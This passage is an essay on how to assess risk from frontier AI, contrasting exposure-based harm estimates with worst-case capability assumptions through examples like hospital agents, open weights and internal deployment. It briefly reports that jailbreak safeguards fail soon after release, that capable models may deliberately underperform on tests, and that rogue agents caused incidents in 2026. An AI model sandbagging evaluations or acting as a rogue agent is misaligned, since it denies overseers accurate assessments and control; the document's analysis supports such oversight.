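People who otherwise disagree accept that an assessment should estimate harm. An essay on AI risk management from Columbia University's Knight Institute recommends starting from the harm and working back to its causes, because reducing one hazard may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities focused on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

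The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably estimate the harm from advanced AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because model evaluations are much less uncertain than estimates of AI risk.

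Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high. They note that a company may set the threshold too strictly if it considers only whether harm is possible, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. The company would therefore need information about exposure when it sets the threshold, but not necessarily in each evaluation.

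Relying on a capability threshold works only while the assumptions behind it remain true. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies' capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack and how. This makes it harder to justify a particular safeguard, because the threshold isn't tied to a concrete way of causing harm. They also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that a performance test may not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

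Few people would deny that harm depends on exposure, but it is less clear how much low exposure should reassure us. In *How not to think about risk*, a blog post that applies the disaster formula to AI, Swords describes a polluted site in New Hampshire. A company had cleaned it until a child could safely eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted further cleaning to raise this to 245 days, which would cost $9.3 million. But the site was a swamp and nobody lived near it. Swords concludes that the agency considered the soil's toxicity but overlooked the lack of exposure.

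The example of the toxic swamp assumes that the swamp stays empty. If somebody drained it and built houses there, exposure would rise sharply even though the soil was no more toxic than before. Building houses takes years, which leaves time to clean the soil. Exposure can rise much faster with an AI agent, because a company can give it a new tool in minutes.

Chemical law also supports the other side. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, cites a case in which the EU's highest court accepted national restrictions on the solvent trichloroethylene, partly because researchers struggled to establish how much exposure would be seriously dangerous. A regulator who cannot tell how much use of an AI model is safe might similarly restrict the model itself. Exposure still affects the harm, but a low exposure figure is reassuring only if somebody knows roughly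 how harm changes with exposure.

A few deployments may cause much of a model's total harm. Differences between deployments can therefore matter to a developer, even though it might object that it has to consider all of them together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, 980 as a chat assistant and 20 as an agent that changes medication lists. If each assistant causes one serious error in ten years and each agent causes five a year, the assistants cause 98 errors a year and the agents 100. A regulator who knew this could prevent about half of the errors by dealing with 2% of the hospitals.

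The Knight Institute essay recommends assessing specific uses for a similar reason. US federal agencies already have to do this for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, under guidance that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration reissued.

The premise that exposure is easy to observe is the weakest of the four. It is true of a single deployment, since a hospital can read its agent's permissions and count its runs. But it is mostly false of a widely used model's total exposure, because the developer cannot do this for every customer. Ziosi and colleagues report that data on where and how people deploy models are scarce, and that researchers often have to reconstruct them from surveys, public registers and voluntary reports.

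Limiting exposure is easier than measuring all of it. A hospital can remove a model's write access without knowing what other hospitals do. A company that hosts a model can close accounts that misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterwards is easier than building a model that refuses it, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. They admitted in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

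Even if all four premises are true, they show only that somebody should measure exposure. The person who tests the model may not be the right person to do it.

### The case for worst-case assumptions

On the opposing view, an evaluator should judge a model as if it will have powerful tools, determined users and no effective safeguards. This view has five premises:

1. A model's exposure usually grows after release.
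2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once somebody has published or stolen them.
3. Developers cannot see everything that people do with their models.
4. For some weapons, one user is enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. A finding of low exposure could become an excuse to release a dangerous model.

Many supporters of this view think the danger lies mainly in what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the risk from general-purpose models often comes from their capabilities, because the same skills can be used for good or ill.

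Growth in exposure can make an old test misleading. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticise several companies for treating a model's test performance as the most it can do. They add that protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) tend to fail within days or even minutes of release.

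An evaluator who assumes the worst case can always imagine a worse one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people can misuse any model, and a test that every model fails cannot help in choosing between models. The evaluator can avoid this problem by assuming the best tools and most skilled attackers that the model is likely to encounter before its next evaluation. This is still a worst case, but it includes a forecast of exposure.

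Existing thresholds often leave that forecast unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often do not specify whether they are assessing the model alone or the model as used by a particular kind of attacker. A model might not help a novice attack a well-defended network but be very useful to an expert. Evaluators who test only with novices would then underestimate the risk. A worst-case evaluation also has to assume some exposure, so the disagreement is about which exposure to assume and whether to state it.

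The strongest reason to assume high exposure is that a developer cannot undo the release of weights. The developer cannot add safeguards to other people's copies or see what they do with them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle, which allows restrictions before anyone has proved a danger, could help states justify limits on AI products that may cause irreversible damage.

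Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most restrictions of this kind. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. A sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restricting models gains little time because publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic biology.

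This objection applies to restricting models, not to testing them under worst-case assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and in 2024 they recommended adversarial tests as an early warning of what attackers could soon do. An evaluator warning a power company needs to assume a skilled attacker with good tools, whether or not anyone delays the model's release.

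Developers also have a limited view of how people use their models, which is another reason for caution. The Knight Institute essay mentions long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken safety training in ways developers did not expect. It compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it.

A developer could ask its customers for more information, but some will not have it and others will not want to share it. The developer should then report the exposure as unknown, or give a wide range, rather than assume that every unknown customer is dangerous or call the exposure low because nobody has reported a problem.

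A model having few users offers little protection against weapons that could kill many people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. But they have argued since 2024 that information is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. An attacker also has to obtain materials, grow the organisms without killing them or getting infected, and spread them. Controls on laboratories and materials can therefore reduce the risk even if the model is available to everyone. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so evaluators need to keep testing how far AI helps with the practical steps.

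A finding of low exposure may also be convenient for the developer. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty in the estimates makes this easy. Exposure is particularly easy to understate because it can depend on a developer's promise about who will have access to the model. A developer might describe a release as limited to a few trusted customers, pass the assessment, and open the model to everybody a month later.

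Capability tests have similar problems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer has little reason to build the most powerful hacking system it can around its own model, because it would then have to admit to releasing something people could use for hacking. Collman and colleagues add that highly capable models may deliberately perform badly on tests. Evaluations therefore need outside checks even if they leave exposure out. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates, or require companies to assign each step of a possible attack to a different assessor.

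### Three cases that test both arguments

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit security flaws. A count of current users would be zero, but the developer will lose all control over the model's tools and permissions on the day of release. Worst-case assumptions work better here than a user count, because the evaluation is the last chance to change the decision to publish.

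Even then, the evaluator has to compare the new model with what attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference marginal risk. In 2024 they and their co-authors found that open models added little risk by finding software flaws automatically but substantial risk by generating intimate images without consent. The finding about software flaws concerned much weaker models, so it is weak evidence about the hacking ability of current ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that developers who always compare a new model with the previous one may come to accept a large total increase in risk through a series of small steps.

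Measuring exposure becomes useful again after release, because other people can still reduce it. To limit the spread of intimate images, payment companies promised the Biden administration to help restrict services for businesses that produce or publish them. Microsoft said it would test a way to remove duplicates of victim-reported images from Bing's search results. According to the Knight Institute essay, a 2025 US law also requires platforms to set up a process for removing such images when victims report them. These measures can reduce how many people see the images without changing the model's capability or propensity.

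Suppose a developer uses a model only internally, where 2,000 employees have it write the company's code and run experiments on other models. An assessor who equated exposure with user numbers would wrongly dismiss this model, because it has few users but may have wider access than any customer would allow. A full account of exposure would include this access, as would a worst-case evaluation. An assessment that began only when the model went on sale would miss it.

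Collman and colleagues found this gap in the March 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which had standards for deployment and security but none for training. Outsiders may not learn of problems during this period either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's reporting duty has important limits and that incidents like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face could go unreported if officials read the duty narrowly.

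The model might also be stolen. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million a year while the model stays inside the company and $1 billion if thieves take it. If there is a 1% chance of theft at the start of the year, the expected loss is

0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1 billion ≈ $11 million

An assessor who ignored theft would get a figure 11 times too low, and one who treated it as certain would get a figure about 90 times too high. The company needs the $11 million estimate to decide how much to spend on security.

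*A weak model with hundreds of millions of users.* A chatbot that can't help with weapons or hacking, even with the best tools, would pass any test of dangerous capabilities. But if 300 million people each have one conversation with it a week, and its advice injures someone in one conversation in a million, it causes 300 injuries a week, or about 15,600 a year.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) raised this kind of problem in comments on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The company argued that large-scale harm would probably come mainly from unintended failures of immature or unsuitable commercial products used on an unprecedented scale, and that the draft had almost entirely missed this. Its example was faulty AI-written code causing a global computer failure like the one that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. It wanted a separate category for unsuitable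 deployment in critical settings. Hugging Face distributes many open models, so it has an interest in moving attention away from rules on models, but the calculation for the chatbot does not depend on its motives.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds are for catastrophes and that consumer protection or medical rules should deal with bad advice. That is reasonable if someone enforces those rules and counts the injuries. Assuming the widest possible use for every model would not help evaluators set priorities here, because a hobbyist's chatbot with 50 users would seem as urgent as one with 300 million.

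### Positions between the two

Several writers argue for judging both the model and its use. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that this must be decided case by case. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, makes a similar point by comparing AI with aviation. Regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies, but they also have rules about who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

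The simplest compromise is to report propensity and exposure separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) divides its research priorities similarly, putting system evaluations under one heading and downstream impact under another. Assessors can then update the number of runs without repeating the propensity test, and readers can tell whether a low risk estimate comes from a well-behaved model or a restricted deployment. The disadvantage is that a company can advertise whichever figure looks better, so a report should always give both.

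An evaluator can also attach conditions of use to a safety finding, much as Khlaaf's operational domains do. Suppose a hospital will accept at most five harmful patient mix-ups a year from its overnight agent. The highest acceptable rate is then

Acceptable rate = Acceptable harmful cases / (Runs × Share harmful)

The agent makes 3,000 updates a night, or 1.095 million a year. If half of all mix-ups would cause harm, the mix-up rate has to stay below about one in 110,000 updates. If a pharmacist reviews the updates and only 5% of mix-ups then cause harm, a rate of one in 11,000 is enough.

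The review also makes the finding much easier to test. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 330,000 runs without a mix-up to support the stricter limit, but only 33,000 for the looser one. Limiting exposure can therefore partly offset the difficulty of measuring propensity. The evaluator could report that the agent is acceptable at this volume as long as a pharmacist reviews its work.

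Such conditions are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier AI*, examines whether governments could license AI after experiments, as they do some other products. One obstacle is defining the product. Carpenter also points out that many people might produce such models where regulators can barely observe them. Conditions would do little to restrain anyone who has copied the weights.

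Another compromise is to reassess a model when its access or use grows beyond an agreed limit, which the EU's Code already encourages in some cases. The limit is hard to choose because a new assessment for every extra user would be wasteful, but a developer who waited for an obviously dangerous change could miss slow growth.

Safety rules in other fields offer some ideas. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020) describes EU rules that require companies to register potentially hazardous chemicals that they make or import in large amounts. A similar rule for AI could be based on the number of runs. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that set two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. If a risk falls between the two, companies have to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate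 to the benefit.

A hospital could adapt this by requiring a new test when the number of updates doubles, and board approval before the agent gets write access to a new kind of record. The limits should depend on the harm in question, because doubling the number of runs matters for patient mix-ups but would be a poor trigger for weapons risks.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

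All of these compromises require somebody to collect the information, and no one party has all of it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know about their models' capabilities and use, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weaknesses. Deployers know most about their own permissions and the people affected. A reasonable division would be:

| Who | What they can measure best | What they need from others |
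|---|---|---|
| Developer | Capabilities, propensities and use of its own services | Customers' tools, permissions and incidents |
| Deployer | Permissions, runs, people affected and fallbacks | How the model behaved in tests, and under what conditions |
| Regulator | Threats, and critical systems that share one model | Reports from developers and deployers |

The Knight Institute essay supports making deployers responsible for the harms of their particular uses, but not for every risk the model might pose. A hospital should investigate how its agent could harm patients, but it lacks the skills and information to work out whether the same model could help somebody build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues think imposing risk thresholds on developers makes most sense where a single event could cause great harm and no company further down the chain could be held responsible.

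*The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a 2026 forum post, opposes leaving nearly all safety expertise with the few companies that build the most advanced models. It cites incidents with rogue agents in the first five months of 2026, some of which affected real people and infrastructure. A developer's tests can reduce the number of such incidents, but the organisation that runs an agent is usually better placed to notice and stop one.

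Developers and deployers also have reasons to judge themselves leniently. The Knight Institute essay therefore recommends that they involve outsiders, and it proposes dividing the work by four criteria from earlier research on regulation: independence, representativeness, expertise and the practical ability to do the work. A hospital's software team may understand the agent's permissions well, but it is not independent and does not represent patients. Patients' groups could help decide which errors matter most, and an outside auditor could check the numbers.

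Dividing the work leaves open who is liable when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people treat safety as a property of the model partly because this makes liability easy to assign, since the developer is liable only if the model fails to meet its safety guarantee. If safety depends on use, responsibility is much less clear. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) instead proposes sorting liability by how frequently a system is deployed and where the harm originates, for example in its data or in later retraining. Exposure would then affect who is liable even if no evaluator had measured it beforehand.

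Responsibility is hardest to assign when the same company plays several roles or a product contains many parts. Ziosi and colleagues note that some companies both develop models and sell products built on them, and that no standard way exists to list everything an AI product depends on. A hospital may buy its agent from a software company that rents a model from a cloud provider. The contracts between the three would need to specify who tests for patient mix-ups, who counts them and who must tell the others when the agent's access changes.
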